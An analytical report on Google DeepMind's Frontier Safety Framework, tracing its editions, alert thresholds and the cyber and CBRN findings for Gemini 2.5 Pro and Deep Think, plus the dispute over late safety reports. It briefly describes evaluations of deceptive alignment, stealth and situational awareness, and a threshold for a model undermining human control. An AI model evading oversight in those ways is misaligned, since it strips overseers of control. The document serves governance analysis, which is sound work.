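# How Google DeepMind handles uncertain capability findings under its Frontier Safety Framework

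## What the framework says to do when a model nears a danger threshold

Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that builds the Gemini AI models, publishes a protocol called the Frontier Safety Framework for the most severe risks those models might create, such as help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The framework first came out in May 2024, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counted four editions in 23 months. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the newest in late September. Like the safety policies of other leading developers, the framework uses thresholds. The company describes a level of dangerous capability in advance, tests its models against it, and sets out extra safeguards for models that reach it.

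Tests seldom show clearly whether a model has crossed such a line, yet the developer must still decide whether to release the finished model. Anthropic (2026), a rival developer, described the problem in a post on the third version of its own policy. Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, not least because stronger models had arrived by the time the work was complete. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly calls model evaluations "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where the harm depends on tacit skill such as laboratory technique.

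One response is precautionary activation, in which the developer applies the safeguards of a higher risk level because it cannot rule out that the model has reached that level. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, without having determined whether the model needed the safeguards.

Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert below the danger threshold. When a model reaches the alert, the company studies the model and draws up a plan, which may range from further tests to the full set of safeguards.

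### From capability level to release decision

The framework starts from Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company's researchers set these levels by tracing the foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and working out the minimum capabilities it would need for each path to be possible. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five CCLs. Three concern misuse by people: CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of beliefs and behaviour. The other two concern models that greatly speed up AI research or fully automate the work of a research team.

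A model reaches the CBRN level when, in scenarios the company has worked out, it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm, and the company's baseline is a world with no generative AI.

These definitions leave more room for doubt than some of the earlier ones. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reached one of the cyber levels if it cut the overall cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, relative to the AI tools of 2024. Since version 3.0, the test has been whether the model adds expected harm at severe scale. This is closer to what people worry about, but harder to measure. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind described its estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios as highly uncertain because of a lack of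 historical and empirical data.

Testers judge how close a model is to a CCL by running early warning evaluations, which are tests of dangerous capabilities. For CBRN risk, these have included multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red-teaming, in which experts try to extract dangerous help from the model. For cyber risk, testers give the model security challenges set at the level of an experienced professional. They also give it scaffolding (surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps) and extra computing time, because without these it would look weaker than the systems people later build with it. Under version 3.1 of the framework, the company runs this assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version of the model only if capabilities have improved enough to undermine the earlier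 reasons for accepting the risk.

Each critical capability level (CCL) has an alert threshold, a set of results below the CCL that indicates a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. When a model reaches this threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the CCL and analyses the risk, with internal and external experts "as needed". The framework sets no deadline or standard of proof for this work.

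The study leads to a response plan, the set of measures the company decides on after the alert. Google DeepMind expects mitigations to be "central to most response plans", so plans that consist only of further tests should be less common. The mitigations fall into two groups, security and deployment. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, its numerical parameters, from theft or tampering. This protection matters because a thief can remove whatever safeguards the developer trained in, a danger that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes. The framework grades security mitigations on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+" for the misuse CCLs, meaning RAND's level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. Deployment mitigations limit what users can get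 out of the model. They include safety training, monitoring, action against abusive accounts and patching jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

If the model has reached a CCL, the company must also write a safety case, a reviewable argument that the risks from the model's capabilities have come down to an acceptable level. The argument can draw on how well the safeguards held up in tests, how widely the company plans to release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what competitors have released. If another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, Google DeepMind counts the risk added by its own release as low.

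As the last step, an "appropriate governance function" inside the company must find the remaining risk acceptable before the model is released externally. A model that hasn't reached any threshold doesn't need a safety case, and the company deems it acceptable for further development and deployment.

Much therefore depends on whether Google DeepMind judges that the model has reached the CCL. The acceptance rules cover models that have reached a CCL and models that have not, but they do not cover models whose status remains unclear. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, the company wrote that when the evidence does not let it rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and mitigates accordingly. As written, this is close to precautionary activation. But the rule appears in a report on one model, and the company did not include it in version 3.1 of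 the framework five months later.

### The safety buffer

The safety buffer is the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL. It exists because nobody tests a model continuously. Only version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, gave figures for how often to test. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, amount of training data, raw computing power and algorithmic improvements. A sixfold increase corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.

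The company would then design the tests to match that schedule. It wanted to be confident that a model would pass them before it came within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL. (To "pass" a test of this kind is the bad outcome, since it means the model can do the dangerous thing.)

An invented example shows how the two figures fit together. Suppose a line of models will reach a CCL at 12 units of effective compute. The alert threshold is a sixth of that, or 2 units. If the company tests at 1, 6 and 36 units, the test at 6 is the first to set off the alert, and effective compute must still double before the model reaches the CCL. If the schedule slips and the tests fall at 1.5 and 15 units, the first test comes too early to set off the alert, and by the second the model has already passed the CCL.

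If a test raises no alert, the model's compute is less than a sixth of the level at which it would reach the CCL, so a next test at no more than six times the current compute will come before the CCL. This spacing does not guarantee much time to act. If a test raised no alert at 1.9 units, the next could come as late as 11.4 units, and its alert would leave only about 5 per cent of growth before the CCL.

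This approach assumes that capability grows steadily with compute. If a new training method made the same line of models dangerous at 5 units of compute instead of 12, the test at 6 would come too late, even though it was on schedule. Better scaffolding can have a similar effect without new training. The three-month testing interval for fine-tuning covers some of these cases, and since version 2.0 the company has reserved the right to test more often, or to move the alert threshold, if progress is too fast for the buffer.

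Version 2.0 dropped both figures and said only that the company intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". The public documents now describe the gap between the alert thresholds and the CCLs only in words. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) places the thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs, while the glossary of version 3.1 places them "marginally earlier". Both documents give the same purpose, to catch a model that might reach a CCL before the next round of tests, so the change may only be in wording. A smaller buffer would also not have to be laxer if the company tested more often. If it tested at every doubling of compute, for example, it could set the alert at half the CCL instead of a sixth. But version 3.1 ties the required assessments to external releases, not to any interval of compute or time, so an outsider cannot work out whether the buffer is wide enough.

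### How the four editions handle doubt

The editions differ most in what follows an alert when the answer is still unclear or the safeguards are not ready.

| Edition | Safeguards not ready after an alert | Model still far from the CCL | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | The company "would" put deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests | No separate rule | No body named |
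| 2.0 (February 2025) | The plan "may involve" a hold until adequate mitigations are possible | The plan may add further capability assessments | Governance bodies, with three councils as examples, approve the response plan |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | No sentence on a hold | The plan may add further capability assessments | An unnamed governance function reviews the safety case |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | No sentence on a hold | The plan may update the alert threshold | An unnamed governance function reviews the remaining risk, with a safety case if the model has reached a CCL |

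Even in version 1.0, the "or" meant that a pause was never the only option. But the stated aim was that, whatever the company chose, no model would reach a CCL without appropriate security or be deployed at a CCL without appropriate safeguards. No later version has anything as firm at the alert stage.

Version 2.0 weakened "would" to "may" but added examples of the bodies that would review and approve a response plan: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

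Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) omits that warning, the council names, the approval of response plans and the sentence about a hold. It replaces them with criteria for accepting risk. If the company's assessment indicates that a model has reached no CCL, the model is acceptable for further development and deployment, so an alert alone does not block release. A footnote adds that such a model would still have some mitigations, as all the company's models do.

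Version 3.0 no longer mentions pausing development, but it keeps what is in effect a hold on release, since a model at a CCL still cannot go to the public until the governance function accepts its safety case. The company also extended that review to large-scale internal use of models at the AI research CCLs, where much of the danger would lie inside Google. Further development of a model past a CCL now depends only on security, and the company may accept security below the recommended level if, for instance, it matches what others apply to comparable models.

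Version 3.1 tightened the wording of the conditions for accepting a model at a CCL, introducing them with "if" instead of version 3.0's "if, for example". The larger change is the addition of the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a threshold below the CCL for harm that is significant but not severe. A TCL is easy to confuse with an alert threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a team member of the research group GovAI, explains that an alert indicates that a model may be approaching a CCL, whereas a TCL is a separate capability threshold with its own assessment and mitigations.

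There are two TCLs so far. One covers CBRN uplift that could lead to significant but not severe harm, and the GovAI author objects that the company never explains where significant ends and severe begins. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out the circumstances it is running in. A model reaches this level when, without further mitigations, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This is unusual in the framework because doubt is enough to trigger the level. The response again depends on the company's judgement. It periodically assesses the risk and adds safeguards on internal use if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

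Version 3.1 also added "updating the alert threshold" as a possible response to an alert, for cases where the company judges the risk acceptable and the model still distant from the CCL. The text does not specify a direction, but when a model triggers an alert while still far from the CCL, the natural change is to raise the threshold. This can be sensible, since an alert that every new model triggers is uninformative and a badly placed threshold should move. But the company whose model triggered the alert also decides whether the threshold was wrong, and the framework requires no outside check. The governance section added in the same version is a single paragraph about clearly allocated responsibilities and escalation procedures. The GovAI author, who considers version 3.1 an improvement overall, notes that it leaves out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

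The glossary also describes response plans as preparation for "future models reaching a CCL", which shifts the focus from the model that triggered the alert to its successors. The company now says it may not choose specific mitigations until a model reaches a threshold, because it cannot always predict what will suit models beyond the current frontier.

### The criticism of 2024 and the company's reasons

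Critics called the commitments weak as soon as version 1.0 appeared, and the wording supports their criticism. The word "commit" does not occur in the document, and Google DeepMind was "aiming" for its testing schedule. Version 1.0 listed five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards but did not match them to the seven CCLs, which Google DeepMind left to future work. It was also unclear whether "deployment" included use inside Google.

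Later versions fixed part of this. Version 2.0 recommended a security level for each misuse CCL and replaced the menu of deployment levels with a single procedure, based on a safety case, for all misuse CCLs. Version 3.0 addressed internal use, at least for AI research. The framework has remained vague about how much evidence is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a comparative assessment published in December 2025, credits Google DeepMind with more detailed inputs to its safety cases than other developers offer, but finds no quantified confidence level or safety margin behind its decisions to accept a risk. It also criticizes the company because it appears to write a safety case after assessing a model's capabilities, when it could argue beforehand that a given set of safeguards would be sufficient. Version 3.1 does not add a quantified confidence level, a safety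 margin or an earlier safety case.

Google DeepMind has explained why it wants flexibility in how it responds. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called the underlying research "nascent" and expected the framework to change a good deal as they learned from using it. They also wrote that stronger safeguards may slow innovation and keep useful capabilities from many people, so a mitigation plan should weigh benefits as well as risks. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defended graded security as a proportionate way to strike that balance. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity", with the most rigorous treatment kept for the most critical threats.

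Google DeepMind's argument that stricter security can hold back innovation is most concrete for cyber risks. In version 3.0, it concedes that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly helps attackers. But because the same technology can automate defence, it judges that higher levels of security are probably not worth the lost innovation. That estimate is open to dispute, but it does address a particular risk. The appeal to immature science is weaker, because it justifies revising the tests but does not settle what to do with a model whose results are unclear today. Anthropic also acknowledged that evaluation science cannot yet give decisive answers, and it applied the safeguards in doubtful cases.

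## What Google DeepMind concluded about Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think

In the summer of 2025, Google DeepMind published test results for two models that reached alert thresholds under version 2.0 of its framework. In June it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company was confident that this model was still below the CCL but was concerned about models that might follow within months. On 1 August it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a related model that explores several hypotheses in parallel before answering. Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and the company could not tell whether the model had also reached the CCL.

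### The cyber alert

Version 2.0 had two CCLs for cyberattacks. Cyber Autonomy Level 1 covered models that could drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, for instance by automating them. Cyber Uplift Level 1 covered models that could help people with high-impact attacks, with the threshold set at a tenfold cut in costs. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* describes how the company tested for both using capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information. The model could run commands and Python scripts, and the surrounding software prompted it to make plans and adjust them.

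The autonomous offence suite, an older set of 102 challenges, tests whether a model can carry out attacks alone. The key skills benchmark, a newer set of 48, came from an outside vendor. To design it, the company picked representative real attacks with the help of threat intelligence and experts, then worked out which skills an attacker would need: reconnaissance, writing tools, using tools and staying hidden. Easy challenges are at the level of a college student, medium ones a graduate student, and hard ones an experienced professional. The table gives both models' scores. The Deep Think scores come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

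| Challenges solved | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Deep Think (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous offence, easy | 74 of 76 | 73 of 76 |
| Autonomous offence, medium | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Autonomous offence, hard | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Key skills, easy | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Key skills, medium | 14 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Key skills, hard | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Between the two rounds, the company made a few of the key skills challenges more realistic and therefore harder. Deep Think did better overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the revised set, so the last row does not mean that Deep Think was worse at hacking.

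A challenge counts as solved if any of up to 50 attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each one has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The scores therefore show whether a model can solve a challenge given many attempts, but give little indication of how reliably it can do so. This is a sensible way to score a danger test, since an attacker can also try again.

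The older suite revealed little about Gemini 2.5 Pro because its easy and medium challenges had become too easy and its hard ones were still too hard. Google DeepMind had retired it by November 2025. A poor score on the suite is evidence against full automation, but it doesn't rule out uplift, because a model that can't carry out an attack alone may still speed up a human attacker in phases the suite does not cover.

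Google DeepMind used the key skills benchmark as a proxy for uplift. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved half of the hard challenges, which the company called "surprisingly high aptitude", and passed the alert threshold. Google DeepMind still judged that the model had not reached the CCL, because it struggled with many of the hard challenges, which most resemble real attacks.

The step from scores to verdict is difficult to check because the CCL is a ratio of costs, and the technical report gives neither the score that sets off the alert nor a way to convert solved challenges into cost reductions. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, had raised the same problem in June 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, where he objected that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually fail to explain why results that often look strong should indicate safety. Perhaps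 no good conversion exists yet and experts have to judge. For Deep Think, at least, Google DeepMind said that cybersecurity experts looked at individual attempts as well as the scores before deciding.

Google DeepMind's response plan for Gemini 2.5 Pro was to test cyber capabilities more often and speed up work on mitigations. The plan did not include a hold on release. The company thought revisions over "the next few months" might produce a model that reached the CCL. It had run some of the additional tests before it published the report, and no model had reached the CCL in those tests.

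Outside testers working in simulated company networks also found Gemini 2.5 Pro much better at cyber tasks than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but they tested an early preview from May, not the final model. Deep Think still met the cyber alert threshold when it came out in August. Google DeepMind wrote that it had by then deployed mitigations and was continuing to test more often, but it did not describe the cyber mitigations.

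### An open question on CBRN

In June, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the CCL for CBRN. The model gave accurate, detailed technical answers that might lower barriers for a low-resourced attacker at several stages. But it did not consistently or completely get the user past the key bottlenecks, and people could already get many of the same answers from Gemini 2.0. The company added that models developed before its next regular round of tests were unlikely to reach any CCL other than the one for cyber uplift. About six weeks later it released Deep Think, although it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN CCL.

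For CBRN the alert gave no advance notice, because the same tests that triggered it also left it uncertain whether Deep Think had reached the CCL. Google DeepMind ran those tests under a separate rule in version 2.0, which provides for testing any top model that may show an exceptional jump in capability. Deep Think scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on two benchmarks, with 34.8 per cent against 21.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge and reasoning, and 60.7 per cent against 31.6 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

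The tests also came before the public release. In May, the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that it was taking extra time for more frontier safety evaluations, VentureBeat reported. By November, the company had concluded that Deep Think was below the CCL, in line with the June forecast, but it had to decide on the release before it knew this.

At the time, CBRN Uplift Level 1 covered models that could significantly help a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols, which are procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. The help had to substantially increase the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. None of the company's tests measures this directly.

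Google DeepMind's multiple-choice tests cover virology, laboratory methods and knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Deep Think scored higher on all of them than the best earlier Gemini model. The company regards this knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so high scores don't establish whether the model could help someone cause such harm, though low scores would have been reassuring.

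Experts also graded the model's answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Some were questions that a non-expert might ask, and others would challenge a specialist with a doctorate and many years of experience. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate. A few were potentially actionable, but again the model did not consistently get through all the key bottlenecks. (The company had no open-ended chemistry questions of its own and left that field to outside testers.)

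Google DeepMind described Deep Think's results on the open-ended questions in almost the same words it had used for Gemini 2.5 Pro, when its conclusion was "no." For Deep Think, it added an in-depth red-teaming exercise in which eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios as an attacker with few resources. In a survey, the experts estimated how much the model would increase an attack's chance of success and how much time it would save the attacker. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind named this exercise, together with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for the alert.

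So the change between June and August may be partly due to a more thorough test as well as a stronger model, and the published results do not separate the two. Outside specialists did test Gemini 2.5 Pro in a role-playing exercise, and they found the steps it gave too broad and high-level to enable an attacker. But the company's own CBRN assessment of that model used only multiple-choice and open-ended questions. If the fifteen experts had worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro, they might have found some uplift from that model too.

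Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, argued that Google DeepMind had never shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities. Part of the argument was that frontier models outperform almost all expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) selected the Gemini 2.5 Pro report as one of three from that spring with some of the most detailed documentation in the industry.

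Uplift on some steps of an attack may barely raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a novice has a 50 per cent chance at each of two steps and a 2 per cent chance at the third. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 per cent. A model that raises the two easier steps to 90 per cent increases that chance to only 1.6 per cent, whereas a model that raises only the hard step to 20 per cent increases it to 5 per cent. This is why the company's threat models, its detailed accounts of how an attack might proceed, concentrate on the bottlenecks, or hardest steps. The company had a good reason to withhold those threat models, which was to prevent misuse, but without them outsiders can't tell whether the uplift the experts found was at a bottleneck.

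Independent testers had only interim results when Deep Think launched. They found it good at distilling complex questions, better at planning than its predecessors, and sometimes able to give actionable technical detail. They also found inconsistencies and inaccuracies that only an expert would notice. These errors matter because an attacker with few resources is less likely to have an expert to catch them.

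Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios to be considered at the alert threshold, and that "further study is required" to determine whether it had reached the CCL. It did not say when it would have an answer. It ran its evaluations on a preliminary version of Deep Think, which had a slightly different thinking prompt and lacked some later changes for handling long answers. The company did not believe these differences meaningfully affected its assessment, but it published no results for the final version to confirm this.

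### AI research and human control

In June, *Gemini 2.5* acknowledged that Google DeepMind did not yet have a dedicated evaluation for Machine Learning R&D Uplift Level 1, which covered models that substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. The company instead based its judgment on Machine Learning R&D Autonomy Level 1, which covered models that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Deep Think reached the alert threshold for autonomy, so the company answered "likely no" on uplift for both. The summary tables omit "likely" and list the result as "CCL not reached".

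Google DeepMind tested autonomy with RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. The company left out two tasks that need internet access. Each task comes with a poor starting solution and a good reference solution written by a person. If these score *s* and *r*, and the model scores *y*, the normalised score is (*y* − *s*) / (*r* − *s*), so 0 means the model did not improve on the starting solution and 1 means it matched the reference.

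Deep Think averaged 0.96, close to the reference solutions but still behind human experts overall. Google DeepMind had set the alert threshold for Gemini 2.5 Pro above human performance, reasoning that short tasks requiring little background are especially easy for AI systems, while real research involves much more context.

A model's weak results on autonomy tests are some evidence that it would give researchers little uplift, but only up to a point. A model that falls short on simplified tasks probably cannot take over a large share of real research, but it might still make researchers much faster. The company recognized this possibility in its cyber tests, noting that a model unable to automate an attack could still help a human attacker. Doubling the pace of AI progress is a demanding standard, so "likely no" may well have been correct in August 2025. But the evidence for it was indirect,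 and the unqualified entry in the table overstates how much the company knew.

Version 2.0 also had two CCLs for deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 2 of 5 stealth challenges. Deep Think solved 3 of 11 and 1 of 4. Google DeepMind left out a stealth challenge that earlier models could solve and assumed that Deep Think would solve it too. The company judged that neither model had reached either CCL. Outside testing of Deep Think for this risk was still under way at launch.

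### Safeguards while the CBRN question was open

Google DeepMind added safeguards to Deep Think before the final CBRN assessment. It wrote that it was taking "a precautionary approach" because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. Interventions in the model and the surrounding system aim to stop the model from giving answers that would materially help an attack, and rate limits make it harder to extract harmful information piece by piece. An automated process reviews past usage for possible misuse, and human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, examine what it flags. In egregious cases, the company can disable the account. Red teams continue to test these safeguards, including with jailbreaks designed to work on any question.

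Google DeepMind argued that making a CBRN weapon takes a long time and many interactions with a model, and that each interaction is another chance to detect the attempt. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who relies heavily on one account, but weaker for one who needs the model for only one or two difficult steps or who spreads questions over several accounts.

The company wrote an internal safety case based on these mitigations and the red-teaming results. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, which also made the release decisions, reviewed the safety case before launch. Version 2.0 did not clearly require one. It required a safety case only for a model that had reached a CCL, and only before "general availability", which Google DeepMind defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. Deep Think's launch may not have met that definition,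 since the model was open only to Google AI Ultra subscribers and had a daily cap on requests, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*.

The doubt about whether Deep Think had reached this CCL also left no stated security requirement unmet. Version 2.0 recommended security in line with RAND's level 2, which the company already had. A finding that Deep Think had reached the CCL would have called for a safety case and a review as well, and both were in place. The company aimed to inform governments about a model at a CCL only if the risk to public safety was material and unmitigated.

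The company argued that level 2 security was enough because the low-resourced actors this CCL concerns are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing the model's weights. Stein-Perlman found the company's claim to have level 2 security "totally credible" but considered that level inadequate and wanted level 3. The company's rationale does not cover the possibility that a capable criminal group could steal the weights and then publish or sell them, putting them within reach of low-resourced attackers.

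Stein-Perlman also complained that the company had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards against misuse, not even whether it used classifiers (separate models that detect and block dangerous answers). OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published outlines of their safeguards and decent evidence that they were robust. Google DeepMind didn't say how often its safeguards for Deep Think failed under attack, so outsiders had to take the council's approval of the safety case largely on trust.

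## The late safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with no safety documentation. It published the technical report with the full test results twelve weeks later, on 17 June. In between, it published and then revised a model card, a short document on how a developer built and tested a model. The first version did not mention the cyber alert.

| Date in 2025 | Days after launch | What Google released | What the public learned about dangerous capabilities |
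|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled experimental | Nothing |
| 9 April | 15 | Public preview for cloud customers | Nothing |
| 16 April | 22 | First model card | The company had run framework tests, but it gave no results |
| 28 April | 34 | Revised card of 17 pages | Results of specific tests, almost certainly with the cyber alert |
| 6 May | 42 | Updated model | Nothing new |
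| 9 May | 45 | Card revised again | The cyber alert, the response plan and a partial retest |
| 17 June | 84 | Technical report | Fuller results and a summary of outside testing |

On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The company had still not published the report on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) drew attention to its absence in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google Cloud dates its public preview of the model to the same day.

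The first edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out a week later. It covered ordinary content safety, such as how often the model broke Google's rules compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google listed tests under the Frontier Safety Framework among its evaluations but gave no results, and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". According to TIME, Google added details of specific tests in the 28 April revision.

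The 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) contains both the alert and the response plan, but it was probably not the first edition to do so. It attributes the alert to the March model and reports findings on the newer May model in separate paragraphs marked as updates, so the main text almost certainly dates from 28 April. If so, the public could read about the alert 34 days after launch, and otherwise after 45 days at the latest.

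The alert concerned the model that people had been using since March. That model had solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges on the newer cyber benchmark, while the version in the June report solved 6. On 6 May, Google released a revision of the kind it had warned about. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) announced that the revision was coming out "a couple of weeks early" so that developers could start using it. Three days later, Google reported in the updated card that it had repeated some of the cyber tests on the revision and found it below the CCL. For the other risks, Google relied on the March model's results, since that model had reached no other alert threshold. This is how the safety buffer is supposed to work, but outsiders saw the evidence on the revision only after its release.

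### The promises and the critics

Nolan and Kahn compare the missing report with three voluntary commitments. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted", including those on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them was responsible. In October 2023, Google accepted a G7 code of conduct, promising to "publicly report advanced AI systems' capabilities, limitations" and appropriate uses.

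The third set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from the Seoul summit in May 2024. Companies promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their safety evaluations, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Two clauses became central to the later dispute. In commitment I, companies agreed to assess a model's risks "before deploying that model" and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". In commitment VIII, they agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks.

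Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told Nolan and Kahn that such failures were "particularly disappointing" because the companies had made these promises voluntarily. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared the launch to selling a car or a plane before looking into its safety.

The first card did not satisfy the critics. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* Bankston's view that this "meager documentation" told "a troubling story of a race to the bottom". Bankston thought the results might be missing because Google had not finished its safety testing, or because it had adopted a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also commented on the card in a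 TechCrunch article, which the institute lists as *Google’s latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*.

The dispute resumed on 29 August with *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive from the campaign group PauseAI. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it by then, and the number later rose to 63. The signatories included the former defence secretary Lord Browne of Ladyton, the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron, and the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft. The letter called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It demanded that Google DeepMind treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for its future safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests.

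The letter overstated one part of its case by describing what appeared a month after launch as only a minimal model card. By 28 April, the card ran to 17 pages and included test results. The letter's complaint about outside testing was stronger, because Google had mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. The June report described their findings over several pages but didn't name them either.

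Other AI companies were also late with safety documentation. TIME noted that OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card, and that xAI had published none for Grok 4 by late August. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because it was close by; Google DeepMind is based in London.

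### Google's replies

In April, a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". In August, the company told Fortune that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). In its defence, Google also said that it had tested the model before release, that the March release was experimental, and that it publishes a full technical report once per model family.

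The claim about testing is hard to assess because the public documents do not date the tests. On 2 April, the spokesperson said that pre-release testing had included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Assurance evaluations are checks by staff outside the model's development team, mainly on content rules and child safety. The spokesperson did not mention the framework's tests for dangerous capabilities. Google listed them in the 16 April card among evaluations held "prior to release", but that card was for the preview, so "release" may have meant the April preview and not the March launch. By 9 May, Google had removed "prior to release" from the passage. Google also wrote in the May card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL, so it may have relied on the older model's results when it launched the new one.

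If Google had finished the cyber tests by 25 March, it launched the model knowing about the alert and did not publish the finding for about a month. That would be acceptable under commitment I, which requires assessment before deployment but not publication. If Google had not finished the tests, it released its most capable model to the public before learning that the model was at an alert threshold. That would be harder to defend under the same commitment, because the company would have been inferring the new model's risks from tests of its predecessor.

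Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model card was missing because the release was "experimental". According to TIME, Google uses limited experimental releases to collect feedback and improve a model. The model card would follow at the production launch, with details of safety tests already done. Google kept to that schedule, publishing the first card two months before general availability. But the release was hardly limited, since Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi spoke.

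As Nolan and Kahn describe it, the White House pledge covers major public releases and has no exception for experiments. The preview was also the same model as the experimental release. In the May card, Google said it would now call the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" instead of "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", the name it had used earlier.

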